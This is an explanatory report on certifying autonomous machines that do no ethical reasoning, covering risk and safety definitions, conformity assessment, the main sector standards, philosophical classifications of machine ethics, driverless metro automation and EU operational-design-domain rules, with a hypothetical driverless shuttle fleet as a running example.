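# Safety certification of autonomous systems that do no ethical reasoning

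## Safety, certification and moral reasoning in machines

Safety certification means checking a machine against requirements and recording the result in writing, usually before anyone relies on the machine. Engineers and public authorities have long certified boilers, lifts and aircraft. They now also certify machines that run without a human operator, such as driverless metro trains, industrial robots and self-driving vehicles. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, call a system autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without human supervision or control. A decision in this sense can be as simple as a robot choosing its own path across a room.

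A recurring example will be a hypothetical fleet of 100 driverless shuttles that run 12 hours a day at up to 25 km/h on a fixed route through a town.

Suppose one of these shuttles brakes for a cyclist because an estimated distance has dropped below a limit in its software. Nothing in the vehicle compares the cyclist's interests with anyone else's. An engineer made that comparison months earlier, when choosing the limit. A generous limit protects the cyclist, but it also makes the shuttle brake more often for people who were never in danger, and standing passengers fall when a bus brakes. The engineer had to decide how to trade off one danger against the other. This is a value judgement made in design, meaning a moral choice that people settle beforehand and write into a requirement, a limit or a threshold. Explicit ethical reasoning, by contrast, is a machine representing moral considerations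 and weighing them while it operates.

### Harm, hazard and risk

Much of the basic vocabulary comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for committees that write standards, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

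Take a kettle of boiling water on a kitchen counter. The hot water is the hazard and a scald is the harm. A toddler who can reach the cord is in what the guide calls a hazardous situation, and the tug on the cord is the hazardous event. ISO and IEC make the probability of harm depend on exposure to the hazard, on the occurrence of the event, and on the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. With made-up numbers: a toddler is within reach on one boiling in 10, pulls the cord on one of those occasions in 10,000, and fails to get out of the way half the time. Then the probability of a scald is

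1/10 × 1/10,000 × 1/2 = 1/200,000 per boiling.

A household that boils its kettle four times a day would expect one scald in about 137 years. A hundred thousand such households would expect about 730 scalds a year between them, so a regulator may need to address a risk that is too small for any one family to notice.

Risk also depends on severity. Lukewarm water is just as likely to spill but does little harm, so the risk is lower. The guide describes risk as a "combination" of probability and severity but gives no formula. Many engineers multiply the two, which is convenient, but this treats one death as interchangeable with some number of bruises, which is a moral position even if the engineer doesn't see it as one.

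For a machine, a hazard is usually a condition the system can get into that leads to harm in some situations but not others. For example, a shuttle rolling with no braking power may cause no harm on an empty street but may kill somebody at a crossing outside a school.

"Safe" is the word that most often misleads outsiders. ISO and IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". Every product contains some hazard, and some risk remains after every precaution, so a kettle that meets its standard will still scald a few people. The guide describes the popular reading of "safe", protection from all hazards, as a misunderstanding, and its advice to drafters is to drop the word where it adds nothing and write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". (Road-vehicle standards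 speak of "unreasonable risk", meaning risk that is unacceptable in a given context by the moral ideas of society.)

ISO and IEC do not fix the tolerable level of risk, but they name several grounds for setting it, including the values of society, the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, and cost effectiveness. They also want committees to revisit the level when technology makes an affordable improvement possible. Electropedia's *safety* (2023), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary that applies to energy-storage systems, includes a note that intolerable risk should be defined case by case. The definition of safety therefore depends on a value judgement that somebody has to make afresh for each kind of product.

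The guide's second qualification is that a safe product protects people from *recognized* hazards that are likely to cause harm. If nobody has thought of a hazard, no estimate includes it, and the product can count as safe until the first accident.

Once a committee or manufacturer has found an intolerable risk, the guide gives an order of preference for reducing it. Changing the design comes first (a shorter cord), then guards and protective devices (a lid that locks), and information for the user last (a warning label). Guards and labels rank lower because people bypass guards, guards break, and many users never read labels.

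### What a certificate promises

Fisher and colleagues distinguish between regulations, standards and certification, which people tend to confuse. Regulations are the rules, policies and laws that an acknowledged authority sets out for safe design and operation. Standards are documents, usually written by a panel of experts, that give guidance on proving compliance. Certification is an independent body's determination that a system does comply, which they describe as a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. A certificate therefore does not prove that a machine cannot hurt anyone.

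ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary for this kind of work, divides assessments into three categories by who carries them out. First-party assessment is done by the manufacturer, or by an outside consultant acting on its behalf and under its control. Second-party assessment is done by someone with an interest in the product as a user, such as a buyer. Regulators who apply product law also count as second parties, because they represent the interests of consumers and the public. Third-party assessment is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user.

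The statements these assessments produce have different names. According to Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project that reproduces the ISO/IEC definitions, a first-party statement is called a declaration, and a second-party statement has no special term. Gaia-X's *Certification* uses that word only for third-party statements. Most writing on autonomous machines uses these terms more loosely. Fisher and colleagues describe a regulator as typically doing the external review, and "certification" commonly means the whole process of getting a machine approved, as it does here.

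For the shuttle fleet the three routes would come to something like this:

- **The manufacturer's declaration.** The maker states that it has checked the shuttle against a list of requirements and that the shuttle meets them. The maker knows the vehicle better than anyone and also profits from a good result. Nobody else need have looked.
- **An independent body's certificate.** People with no stake in the sale have examined the evidence and agree that the shuttle meets the requirements. Their certificate reaches only as far as the task they were given. If that was the braking system, the certificate has no bearing on whether the cameras can pick out a pedestrian at dusk.
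- **An authority's approval.** The authority gives permission to sell or run the shuttles, on the ground that they satisfy the legal conditions. This is the one with direct legal force. It does not imply that officials tested the vehicle themselves, since an authority can rely on standards and on other people's evidence.

A real project may well need all three: the declaration, the certificate and the approval. Each is relative to the stated requirements. Under the ISO/IEC wording that Gaia-X reproduces, a statement of conformity conveys assurance that the product fulfils the requirements, but does not by itself provide a contractual or other legal guarantee. If the requirements give a stopping distance for dry asphalt but don't cover wet leaves, all three documents can be correct and the shuttle can still slide through a crossing when there are wet leaves on the road.

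### The main standards

Fisher and colleagues counted nearly 900 ISO standards for the automotive sector alone, and they note that regulators never use many of the existing standards. Each sector relies mainly on a few standards, some of which are related. For example, ISO 26262, for cars, began as an adaptation of the general standard IEC 61508. In the table, functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from faults and malfunctions. Safety of the intended functionality means the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation, or that people misuse in foreseeable ways.

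| Sector | Standard | What it covers | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | IEC 61508 | Functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems | 2010 |
| Road | ISO 26262 | Functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles | 2018 |
| Road | ISO 21448 | Safety of the intended functionality of road vehicles | 2022 |
| Rail | EN 50126 | Reliability, availability, maintainability and safety over a railway system's life | 2017 |
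| Rail | EN 50129 | Safety-related electronic systems for signalling | 2018 |
| Machinery | ISO 12100 | General method of risk assessment and risk reduction for machines | 2010 |
| Machinery | ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and the installations around them | 2025 |
| Aviation | DO-178C | Software in airborne systems | 2011 |
| Aviation | ARP4754B | Development of civil aircraft and their systems | 2023 |

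The years refer to the editions current in spring 2025. Committees were revising several of these documents at the time, including IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, so readers who need the edition in force in late 2026 can check the publisher's catalogue.

In 2020, Fisher and colleagues complained that most existing standards covered autonomy and uncertainty little or not at all. That is somewhat less true now. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers vehicles that misjudge the scene even though all their parts work.

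### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

None of the standards in the table requires a machine to reason about ethics, but philosophers have tried to work out what moral standing, if any, a machine that does no such reasoning has. They usually start from a scale by James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (Moor, 2009) defines an *ethical impact agent* as any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Examples include a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the need to exploit children as riders.

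An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, typically for safety or security. Moor's examples are devices that warn pilots when the ground or another aircraft is too close, and cash machines that check an account before paying out. He describes these as designed reflexes. Machines can also have built-in vices, and his example is a home computer infected with a virus that makes it send spam.

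*Explicit ethical agents* can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor describes them as acting from ethics, not merely according to it. *Full ethical agents* can do this too, and they also have consciousness, intentionality (their mental states are about something) and free will. His main example is normal adult humans.

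Some philosophers reject the word "agent" for the lower part of this scale. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that Moor's weaker agents are not agents at all. *Artificial Morality and Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field, reaches a similar conclusion about the first two kinds, on the ground that the moral quality of a watch lies in its use and that of a warning device in its designers' work. The dispute makes little difference to certification, because an assessor has to examine the reflex and the choices of the people who specified it in either case.

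A more troublesome point is that Moor himself concedes, in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), that the difference between an implicit and an explicit agent may sometimes be only a matter of degree. He also writes in both essays that to aim only for implicit agents is to be content with too little. Yet the objection to robot ethics that he takes most seriously is that computers lack common sense and work best in well-defined domains, which are where a built-in reflex is most likely to be enough.

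### Operational and functional morality

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, and the philosopher Colin Allen classify machines by autonomy and ethical sensitivity, where Moor uses a single scale. Autonomy is what a machine can do by itself, and ethical sensitivity is its ability to register morally relevant facts. A hammer has neither. *Artificial Morality and Machine Ethics* gives a child safety lock as an example of some sensitivity with no autonomy, and an aircraft autopilot as an example of a lot of autonomy with little or no sensitivity.

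Wallach and Allen distinguish operational from functional morality. Sherwin Yu, reporting on Wallach's work for Yale Scientific, explains that a machine has *operational morality* when the moral significance of its actions lies entirely with the humans who design and use it. *Functional morality* is the machine's own capacity to assess moral challenges and respond to them. The border between the two depends on how well designers can foresee what the system will encounter. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* explains that the designer of a simple system in a limited context may be able to work out every option the system will meet and program a response to each. As the system's autonomy and sensitivity grow, the designer can no longer anticipate every possibility.

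The categories of operational and functional morality are less clear-cut than they seem. According to *Artificial Morality and Machine Ethics*, Wallach and Allen classify the autopilot as having functional morality, though a device with almost no ethical sensitivity can hardly assess a moral challenge. Yu, however, reports that Wallach held that the most advanced machines of the day had only operational morality. The foresight criterion is the more useful part of the scheme because an engineer can at least try to apply it.

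An automatic emergency brake in a car is easy to classify as an implicit ethical agent with operational morality. It resembles Moor's aircraft warning devices, except that it acts where they only alert. Its designers chose how certain the system must be of a collision before it brakes, knowing that a lower threshold would protect pedestrians better but risk more rear-end crashes.

A driverless train has far more autonomy but no more moral insight. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, call the driverless trains of their day "ethically oblivious". Such a train is again an implicit agent on Moor's scale, and its place on the two dimensions is beside the autopilot. Allen and colleagues do not think machines can remain oblivious indefinitely. They write that a machine that causes harm in ignorance is as blameless as a toaster that catches fire, but that in a complex system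 this blamelessness does little to protect the people harmed. In their view, such a system has to be aware of possible harm and choose its actions accordingly.

The self-driving car is harder to classify. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody designs or expects such a car to make decisions in moral situations, and that responsibility passes to the human when a dilemma arises. By that description the car is an implicit agent like the other two, although a driverless shuttle has no human on board to take over. *Artificial Morality and Machine Ethics* describes autonomous vehicles as facing outright moral dilemmas. The two accounts are compatible, because a machine can be in a dilemma without recognising it.

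Moor's remark about degrees is relevant to the car, however. Its planning software might assign a penalty of 1 to a hard stop and 1,000 to passing close to a pedestrian, then choose the path with the lowest total. The engineer ranked people above comfort, and the software doesn't represent why a pedestrian matters, so it is natural to call this implicit. The label less clearly fits software with several hundred such penalties, or with weights that come from training data instead of an engineer's decision.

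In *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), Wallach accepts that designers of simple applications can anticipate every situation and program the right responses. He argues that any robot likely to meet circumstances its designers could not anticipate will need some explicit method of evaluating its options. A self-driving car allowed on any public road is likely to meet such circumstances.

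## Judging whether a machine can do without moral reasoning

Driverless metros come close to what Wallach calls a simple application, although they carry millions of people. Allen and colleagues called such trains ethically oblivious and asked whether they should stay that way. They imagined an out-of-control driverless train with five railway workers on one track and a child on the other, and asked whether its software should take into account who is on each track.

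Cities have since built many driverless metro lines without answering the question. *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), a brief from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), reports that 60 urban areas had at least one fully automated line at the end of 2023, up from 13 in 2000. These lines totalled 2,279 km, or 11% of the world's metro length. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) gave less than half that length, 1,026 km, for the end of 2018. Riyadh has since opened a driverless network of six lines and 176 km, the longest in the world according to Gulf News' *List* (2025).

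### How the train stays safe without a driver

IEC 62267 (IEC, 2009), the standard for automated trains, starts from the jobs that drivers and other staff do on an ordinary train and identifies what could replace them. It defines grades of automation from 0 to 4. At grade 2 the train accelerates and brakes by itself, but somebody sits in the front cab, watches the track and stops the train if there is danger. At grade 4 there are no staff on board.

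| Job | Who is responsible at grade 2 | Who is responsible at grade 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe route, distance between trains, speed | Equipment | Equipment |
| Accelerating and braking | Equipment | Equipment |
| Avoiding obstacles and people on the track | Staff | Equipment |
| Doors, gaps and safe departure | Staff | Equipment |
| Putting trains into service and monitoring their condition | Staff | Equipment |
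| Detecting and handling emergencies | Staff | Equipment, control-centre staff, or both |

Passengers on a grade 2 train may believe that the person in the cab keeps it from hitting the train in front, but equipment already does this. Engineers call it automatic train protection. It tracks the train's position and speed and works out how far the train would travel before it stopped:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking rate).

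In a made-up example, a train travelling at 72 km/h (20 m/s) takes 2 seconds to start slowing and then brakes at 1 m/s². It covers 40 m before it starts to slow and 200 m while braking, so it needs 240 m to stop. If the track ahead is clear for only 240 m, the equipment applies the brakes as soon as the train exceeds 72 km/h.

Choosing the braking rate is another value judgement made in design. If an engineer allows for wet rails and assumes 0.8 m/s², the distance rises to 290 m. This makes a collision less likely, but it also keeps trains further apart, so the line carries fewer people at rush hour. Some of the people it can't carry may drive instead, which is usually more dangerous than taking the train.

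None of this helps a person who falls off the platform. At grade 2 the member of staff in the cab looks out for that. At grade 4 designers mostly try to keep people off the track in the first place. IEC limits the standard to trains on an exclusive guideway, meaning a track that one transport system uses without interference from others. It has clauses on platforms enclosed by screens and doors, open platforms with detection systems, barriers along the track, and devices that detect intruders and obstacles. If a detector finds somebody on the track, the usual response is to stop the trains. A platform door works the same way for a toddler and for a drunk adult, so nothing in the system has to tell them apart. (The track is not always completely closed, and IEC includes a clause on level crossings.)

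The railway's design also removes most of the dilemma that Allen and colleagues described. A train cannot steer, and modern signalling normally locks the points once it has set a route for an approaching train, so neither a driver nor a computer could send a runaway train down the other branch at the last moment. Engineers work on making brake failure rare and on keeping trains out of places where people are working. People still had to weigh the workers' lives against other things, such as the cost of closing a line for repairs, but they did that when they wrote the rules for work zones.

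IEC does not require a safeguard against every hazardous situation it lists, because the risk is often tolerable without one. The railway authority decides whether the risk is tolerable, in agreement with the safety regulator, under IEC 62278, the international counterpart of EN 50126. (The counterpart of EN 50129 covers the electronic signalling.) IEC calls its list a minimum and says that each new line needs its own hazard analysis, since an unusual design or location can create new hazards. It published a non-binding generic analysis, IEC (2011), to help with this. Because tolerable risk depends on local values, two cities could buy the same train, make different decisions about platform doors, and both comply with the standard.

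The operating record of automated metros is encouraging, though it is hard to say how encouraging. Metro automation began in 1981, and UITP says the trains carry millions of passengers safely and reliably every day. But UITP represents operators and their suppliers, and its general statement gives no accident rate. A fair comparison with ordinary metros would also need to separate the effect of removing the driver from the effect of platform doors, which cities can also install on lines with drivers.

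### When stopping is not safe

Stopping is the right response to most problems on a metro, including a lost signal, a door that will not close or an object on the rails. It can be the wrong response to a fire in a tunnel, because it may leave several hundred people in the smoke, a long walk from an exit. Operators therefore generally plan to keep a burning train moving, if it still can, to the next station, where passengers can get out and firefighters can reach the train.

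This rule can also fail. The train may lose power, or the fire may be at the next station. Passengers may force the doors and walk into the tunnel while other trains are still running. Operators take that last possibility seriously, and UITP lists a 2025 publication on it called *Spontaneous Evacuation in GOA4 Lines* (GOA4 is grade 4).

Handling emergencies is the only job in the table that may stay with people at grade 4. IEC allows the equipment, staff in the control centre, or both to do it. On a hypothetical line, a smoke detector raises the alarm, and software follows a rule that somebody wrote years earlier, which is to continue to the next station and hold the trains behind. Staff in the control centre then look at the video, talk to the passengers and decide whether to evacuate. They may face hard choices, such as which end of the train to clear of smoke if the tunnel fans can push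 it in only one direction.

Allen and colleagues were sure that most passengers would continue to believe that some crises need human judgement, and sometimes ethical judgement. The standard seems to allow for that view. This limits what we can conclude from the metro. The train does no moral reasoning, but it belongs to an organisation that can keep someone on duty who does. A manufacturer who copies the train without the control centre cannot rely on the same safety argument.

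### Five conditions

None of these rail standards contains a general test for whether a machine needs moral reasoning. The five conditions below are this report's own synthesis, based mainly on the metro.

1. The relevant situations can be bounded. People can list what the machine will meet, at least by type, and they have some way of keeping other things out. The metro has closed track and a standard list of hazardous situations to start from. The condition fails if any passer-by can create a new kind of situation.
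2. Harm can be described in quantities that the machine measures. Automatic train protection needs positions, speeds and distances, and these are enough to prevent a collision. They would be no use for preventing humiliation, which matters a great deal to somebody who needs help with washing.
3. A safe state is nearly always reachable. A stationary train is usually safe, and the operator has a plan and staff for the tunnel fire, where it isn't. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of stopping.
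4. Value conflicts can be settled beforehand. A frightened passenger may want to open the doors between stations, although this could put them and others in front of a train. An authority can settle this with a general rule because the considerations are much the same each time. It is much harder to do so when the right answer depends on what a particular person wants.
5. An accountable party settles them. For the metro this is the railway authority, in agreement with the regulator. Without such a party a programmer will settle the conflict anyway by typing in a number, perhaps without noticing.

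The conditions are matters of degree, and strength in one can partly make up for weakness in another. A slow machine that can stop anywhere can cope with more surprises than a fast one. Assessors can easily misjudge a machine if they look only at normal running. For example, a metro that never caught fire would meet the third condition without a control centre.

The shuttle fleet meets the conditions less fully than the metro. At 25 km/h a shuttle can stop within a few metres, and stopping is usually safe, though a stationary shuttle can block an ambulance. The town and the manufacturer can settle the value conflicts and take public responsibility for their decisions. Distances to cyclists are measurable, but it is harder to determine whether a man waving in the road is a police officer or a drunk. The first condition is the most doubtful, since anyone can walk, cycle or push an object into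 the street. The fleet also cannot automatically use the metro's IEC standard, which excludes electronically guided vehicles that use optical or similar sensors unless the transport authority specifically asks to include them.

### What the two sides mean by moral reasoning

Philosophers have mostly argued about the more general question of whether anyone should build "artificial moral agents". Part of the disagreement is about what the term covers.

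*Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) makes the sceptical case. It defines an artificial moral agent as a robot that can reason morally about a situation without real-time human input, and whose reasoning goes beyond decisions about safety and security. On this definition, a machine that only prevents injuries is not a moral agent, however sophisticated it is.

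The main defence of artificial moral agents comes from Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*. They reserve the term for Moor's explicit and full agents, but they require little for an agent to count as explicit. Their example is a car about to crash that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number, on the grounds that this maximises happiness and that maximising happiness is right. They think a very simplistic version could probably be built already.

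Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reply that this is a safety feature with a counting rule. An assessor would probably struggle to decide between the two descriptions, because the software might contain only the counts, and the utilitarianism might exist only in the engineer's notes. If so, the engineer made a value judgement during design, and the car does no explicit ethical reasoning.

In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy dismisses machine ethics as misguided. Yampolskiy told Luke Muehlhauser, in an interview about the paper, that the goal of machine ethics is an artificial ethicist that passes moral judgement on humanity, including who lives and who dies. That is closer to Moor's full ethical agent, which Formosa and Ryan mostly leave out of their argument. A person could agree with Yampolskiy about artificial ethicists and still think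 the counting car is a good idea.

### Is safe design enough?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that many ordinary machines can hurt people. Engineers have always dealt with such dangers by adding safety features, such as guards on lawn mowers and sensors on lift doors, or by restricting where people use the machine, such as keeping chainsaws out of daycare centres. They see no reason to treat robots differently. They also distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is in such a situation, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Another of their examples is Corti, software that listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk of a heart attack, while a human operator decides what to do.

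Yampolskiy told Muehlhauser that AI should be treated like any other product and judged by whether it strictly follows its formal specification. He argued against letting machines make moral decisions because people could not regain moral oversight once they gave it up, and would have no way to reward or punish a machine for its mistakes. Both reasons support keeping people in charge, roughly as a metro does with its control centre. His test does not assess the specification itself, and somebody still has to be responsible for the values written into it.

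*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate replies to van Wynsberghe and Robbins from several machine ethicists, who often disagree with one another. Fabio Fossa rejects the point about moral roles. He argues that if a task requires moral agency when a human does it, anyone who automates the whole task has delegated a moral role, and must either ignore the moral side or build some response to it into the machine.

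A metro driver who watches the track and deals with fires presumably needs some moral agency. The metro's designers made part of this job unnecessary with barriers, turned part of it into fixed rules, and could leave the rest with the control centre. This suggests that there are options besides ignoring the need for moral agency or building it into software. Fossa's argument is stronger for a task that nobody can divide up in this way.

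Formosa and Ryan accept that a safe toaster is enough, but they describe three kinds of case in which they think safety falls short:

- Doing nothing allows harm. A safe robot will not push anyone into a river, but it will not rescue anyone either.
- The safety of several people has to be weighed up. Their examples are a robotic triage nurse and the car that cannot avoid a crash, which needs a discussion of its own.
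- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses medicine.

All three kinds occur on a driverless metro. If somebody faints and falls onto an open track, a train that does nothing will kill them. When one train is on fire, the operator may hold the train behind it in the tunnel, which puts its passengers at some risk to benefit others. A passenger who wants to get out between stations may find the doors locked. People settle each of these cases with a rule, so facing such a case does not show that a machine has to reason about it. Formosa and Ryan also require that handing the judgement to humans be impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable. But they seem to mean humans who act at the time, which leaves out those who decided beforehand, such as whoever chose the counting rule for Formosa and Ryan's car before it left the factory.

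The patient who refuses medicine is a better example for their side, because the right response depends on the patient. Fossa gives a similar example, in which a care robot feeds and hydrates a very weak woman without hurting her. She is of sound mind and decides to stop eating, but the robot carries on. The robot is safe by its specification, but many people would say that it wrongs her. They seem right, and a certificate that covered only physical injury would miss the problem.

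Even so, the robot may not need explicit reasoning. Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to Poulsen and colleagues, argues that the care robots of the time could manage with rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x". A patient's request can be one of those facts, and only the programmers need to understand the ethical principles behind the rules. For Fossa's case, a designer could add a rule that the robot stops feeding a competent patient who refuses. But somebody would have to assess whether the woman is competent, and assess it again if she changes her mind or becomes confused. Rosas himself thinks a robot might need some moral reasoning if it had to make patients feel cared for.

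Adam Poulsen proposes a compromise in which a powered wheelchair lets an impatient user control its speed and direction, to respect their independence, but takes back control if they are about to hit something. The safety rule always comes first. This is attractive for certification because an assessor could examine the safety rule without deciding what independence is worth. The compromise works only for conflicts in which safety should take priority, and in Fossa's case it would keep the robot feeding.

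### Situations that designers did not foresee

Wallach argued for explicit evaluation on the grounds that designers cannot anticipate everything. Allen and colleagues attribute this partly to complexity, because hundreds of engineers in different companies contribute to one machine and perhaps none of them fully understands how it will react to something new. Ben Byford, in Poulsen and colleagues, says that a machine with only safety features may do nothing when it meets a situation that is ambiguous or that its code doesn't cover. He thinks moral capabilities might let it do something useful instead.

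How much this matters depends on how bad it is for the machine to do nothing. A metro train that stops for an unrecognised object annoys its passengers, but a rescue robot that stops has failed at its job. The third of the five conditions is therefore important here. If stopping is safe, designers can leave many situations off their list, because the machine has an acceptable response to those nobody thought of.

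The machine may also lack something other than ethics. A train without a smoke detector can't detect the fire, so a moral theory in its software would not help. Rosas makes a similar point about Corti, which can't yet send ambulances on its own because it can't reliably judge whether the caller is having a heart attack. Once it could, he thinks, its narrow task would still need no ethical reasoning. Moral reasoning would help in a smaller set of cases, where the machine detects the relevant facts but has no suitable rule for them. Rosas expects such cases to become common if machines learn to reason about any subject and move around freely.

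Susan and Michael Anderson are more optimistic. In their projects, a learned ethical principle drives all of a machine's behaviour, and they report that this has worked even in unanticipated situations. Their evidence comes from their own work. Alan Winfield, writing alongside them in 2019, said that the only explicit ethical agents were a handful of laboratory prototypes. He does not accept that complexity is a special reason for building them, since every robot behaves somewhat unpredictably in a world with people. He adds that if they ever became practical, they would need tougher verification than other robots before anyone certified them as safe. A manufacturer who adds moral reasoning to make up for gaps in the safety argument might therefore make that argument harder.

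Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict the machine's surroundings. Nobody can predict AlphaGo's next move in the board game Go, but this is not a moral problem because the program can only play Go. Yampolskiy accepts a similar limit. When Muehlhauser suggested that safety engineering would be insufficient for fully autonomous machines with general intelligence, Yampolskiy agreed and said that nobody should build them because they could never be safe.

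Formosa and Ryan answer that restriction has drawbacks. They discuss a later proposal by Robbins to "envelop" machines, the way a dishwasher keeps dishwashing inside a box. For self-driving cars, this would mean zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Everywhere else, people would still depend on human drivers, whom Formosa and Ryan consider more dangerous. Even inside the zones, a car could break down or an animal could get in.

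Driverless metros operate within an envelope of this kind, and the existence of 2,279 km of them suggests that the idea works where a city is willing to pay for tunnels, barriers and platform doors. Streets are different because they already have other users. Banning cyclists from the shuttle route would make the fleet easier to certify but would displace them, possibly onto a busier road.

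## Defining where and when the machine may operate

A town that does not want to ban cyclists can instead confine the shuttles to one route, and their operator can leave them in the depot when it snows. Engineers write such limits down as an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions of place, weather, time and traffic for which they designed the system. The system here is an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within those conditions.

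*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains the EU's rules for approving the ADS of driverless vehicles. Its definition of an ODD closely follows SAE J3016, the engineering association SAE International's classification of driving automation, which has six levels, numbered 0 to 5. A Level 4 vehicle, such as the shuttle, drives itself without a human to fall back on, but only inside its ODD. A Level 5 vehicle would have no such limits.

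Under the EU rules, the manufacturer sets the ODD. This gives it a lot of influence over how its vehicle is assessed, because the ODD determines what the vehicle must be able to do. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, gives the example of roads where junctions have no traffic lights. A vehicle that uses these roads may need to turn without a signal to hold back other traffic, while one that stays on motorways may not. The ODD also helps testers decide which scenarios to generate.

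### Attributes, ranges and combinations

An ODD is a list of attributes with a permitted range for each. ISO 34503, the international standard for writing one, sorts the attributes into scenery (such as roads and junctions), environmental conditions, and dynamic elements (mainly other road users). The JRC points to the same groups in PAS 1883, a British specification, and to an SAE lexicon that also covers road surfaces, roadside objects and connectivity. There is no single agreed vocabulary yet. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises United Nations papers on vehicle rules, reports that in spring 2026 the UN's working group on automated driving put an ODD taxonomy on its list of topics for later.

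The ranges should have numbers and units wherever possible. A tester can check whether a shuttle stops when rain exceeds 5 mm per hour, but "bad weather" is too vague to test. Whoever writes the list also has to decide whether conditions it leaves out, such as hail, are forbidden or allowed. Forbidding them will sometimes strand passengers unnecessarily, but allowing them lets the shuttle drive in conditions that nobody examined.

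The ODD needs limits on combinations of conditions as well as separate ranges, because two conditions can each be acceptable alone and dangerous together. Suppose the shuttle takes half a second to react, and its sensors reliably detect a pedestrian at 30 m in dry weather but at only 15 m in heavy rain. On a dry road it brakes at 4 m/s², so from 25 km/h it needs about 9.5 m to stop. On wet leaves it can brake at only 2 m/s² and needs about 15.5 m. The shuttle has enough room to stop on leaves without rain, or in rain on a clean road, but with both it may be half a metre short. Slowing to 15 km/h reduces the stopping distance on wet leaves to about 6.4 m, so the ODD can allow the combination at that speed.

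GlobalAutoRegs reports that WMG, a research department of the University of Warwick, proposed wording in the UN discussions to make clear that dependencies exist between the values of attributes as well as between the attributes themselves.

### A domain for the shuttle

The limits in this table are invented, but a real ODD would have the same kinds of entry and many more of them.

| Attribute | Limit | Who or what checks it |
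|---|---|---|
| Place | A mapped town route of 20 km, on roads with a speed limit of 30 km/h or less | Satellite positioning and a map |
| Time | 07:00 to 19:00 | Clock |
| Light | At least 10 lux at road level | Light sensor |
| Rain | Up to 5 mm per hour | Rain sensor and weather radar |
| Visibility | At least 100 m | Visibility sensor |
| Ice and snow | None; air temperature of at least 3 °C | Thermometer and a morning inspection by staff |
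| Other road users | Pedestrians, cyclists and motor vehicles, but no marches, street markets or races | Cameras, laser scanners and the town's events calendar |
| Connection | No gap of more than 5 seconds in contact with the control centre | Communications unit |
| Combination | No more than 15 km/h if rain exceeds 2 mm per hour or there are leaves on the road | Rain sensor and staff inspection |

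Several of the checks depend on people. If the clerk who keeps the events calendar forgets to list a market, the shuttle will drive into it. The European Commission requires the manufacturer to write and submit, with its application for approval, an operating manual that covers such arrangements, including environmental limits, maintenance and any need for an operator.

Setting the temperature limit at 3 °C is a value judgement, like setting the metro's braking rate. The limit will cancel many winter journeys that would have met no ice, and the manufacturer's accident figures will not include anyone who slips while walking instead.

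### What has to happen at run time

Point 3 of Annex II to the EU regulation requires the ADS to determine, while the vehicle is in use, whether the ODD conditions for activation are met. For the shuttle, this means comparing every available reading with its limit before the first departure. A missing reading needs its own rule, since a broken rain sensor may report 0 mm per hour.

Once the shuttle is moving, the ADS must detect when a condition no longer holds, and respond. It must also anticipate leaving the ODD. Closing time is easy to anticipate. Weather radar might give ten minutes' warning of rain, enough for the shuttle to reach the next stop and let everybody off. CEDR, the association of European road directors, describes similar cases involving bad weather, road works, traffic jams and tunnels, in which the ADS receives information about a condition further down the road. In a car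 with a driver on standby, the ADS can use the extra time to hand over control, but the shuttle has to use it to find a good place to stop.

When the vehicle reaches a boundary of the ODD, the ADS must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre and warn the operator, if there is one. The manoeuvre ends in a minimal risk condition, which the European Commission defines as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". A sensible manufacturer will try to make the vehicle respond before it reaches the boundary. For example, the shuttle could stop taking new passengers when rain reaches 4 mm per hour. The regulation allows such strategies, including temporary cuts in speed.

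Point 5 requires the vehicle to slow to a standstill "in the safest possible place", taking account of the surrounding traffic and the road, and to signal to passengers and other road users what it is doing. In ordinary stops the ADS should aim to decelerate at no more than 4.0 m/s², but the Commission allows harder braking after a severe failure. At 4.0 m/s² the shuttle would stop from 25 km/h in 1.7 seconds and 6 m, once the brakes were fully on.

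That is quite hard for a standing passenger carrying shopping. Point 1 of the same annex sets a lower limit of 2.4 m/s² for normal driving with standing passengers, unless specific traffic rules apply or there is a reason, such as an emergency, to exceed it. Neither point specifies which limit applies when a shuttle stops because of rain. Rain that has been building up for ten minutes is hardly an emergency, so the lower limit seems right. Using it increases the braking distance to 10 m.

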